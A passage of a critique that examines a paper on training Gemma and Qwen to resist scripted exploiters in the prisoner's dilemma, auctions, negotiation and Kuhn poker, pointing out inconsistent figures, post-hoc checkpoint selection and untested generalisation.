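To estimate the first penalty, the researchers used one or two scripted exploiters per game. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, one always defected and the other alternated between cooperating and defecting. The table shows the exploiters' average score lead over each model, which isn't the same as exploitability in general-sum games.

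| Game | Model | Original model | After imitation | After the full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Gemma | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Qwen | 5.000 | 3.125 | 1.250 |
| Auction | Gemma | 0.146 | 0.000 | 0.021 |
| Auction | Qwen | 0.042 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Negotiation over one sum | Gemma | 0.000 | 3.000 | 2.000 |
| Negotiation over one sum | Qwen | 1.500 | 2.000 | 0.000 |
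| Negotiation over several items | Gemma | 0.063 | 6.031 | 0.141 |
| Negotiation over several items | Qwen | 0.781 | 1.719 | 2.031 |
| Kuhn poker | Gemma | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Kuhn poker | Qwen | 0.705 | 0.347 | 0.000 |

Imitation increased the exploiters' lead in five of the ten cases: all four negotiation results and Qwen's auctions. Arumugam and colleagues attribute this to examples of cooperative play, which taught the models to concede too much. They say the damage was consistent across all games, but imitation reduced the lead in four cases, including both models in poker. Elsewhere, the paper gives different figures for Gemma in the prisoner's dilemma, where the lead rose from 0.703 to 0.828 after imitation and returned to 0.703 after the full method.

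Compared with the original models, the full method reduced the lead in five cases, increased it in four and left it unchanged in one. Imitation had made Gemma easier to exploit in negotiations over several items. The full method reversed nearly all of that effect, but the original model was still slightly harder to exploit. The training also raised Gemma's payoff in that game from 6.04 to 10.93. Qwen got worse in the same game, partly because the software had trouble finding the offers in its long replies.

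Qwen's poker result depends on when training stopped. The exploiters had no lead at step 75, but by the end of training they led by 0.847, a larger lead than they had against the original model. The table uses step 75, and choosing that version after seeing the results makes the method look better.

It is also unclear how much the exploitation penalty contributed. The training method compares several attempts at the same game and rewards those that score above the group's average. Subtracting the same penalty from every attempt has no effect, because the average falls by the same amount. Arumugam and colleagues explain this problem and report calculating a separate penalty for each attempt, but their published algorithm subtracts a single penalty from all of them. They also do not report a comparison with models trained in the same way on payoffs alone, which could have shown whether the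 penalty helped.

### Whether resistance carries over to a new adversary

The models were tested against the same scripted exploiters they were trained against, so these results don't show that the models would resist an unfamiliar adversary. The paper defines a measure of performance against different opponents but gives no results for it.

Training against a few exploiters can teach a player a new weakness. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player that trains only against opponents that always play rock or always play scissors can learn to always play rock. Neither opponent can then beat it, but it loses every round to an opponent that always plays paper.

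In the prisoner's dilemma, Arumugam and colleagues treat tit-for-tat as the target behaviour, and it loses little to an opponent that always defects. But their matches last only eight rounds, so an adversary could defect in the last round without retaliation, as GPT-5 did in ten-round matches.

The Go experiments give more direct evidence that learning to resist some adversaries may not protect a program against new ones. KataGo learned to beat the adversaries it trained against, but newly trained adversaries could still beat it. AlphaExploitem's success against new opponents doesn't contradict this, because those tests measured how well the program exploits others.

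Researchers could test the models much more thoroughly in Kuhn poker, which has only 12 decision points, each defined by a player's card and the betting so far. They could sample a trained model's action many times at each point, estimate the probability of each action and calculate the best response exactly. Because each match lasted six hands, they would also have to check whether earlier hands changed the model's play. In the negotiation games, they could train a new adversary against a frozen copy of the model.
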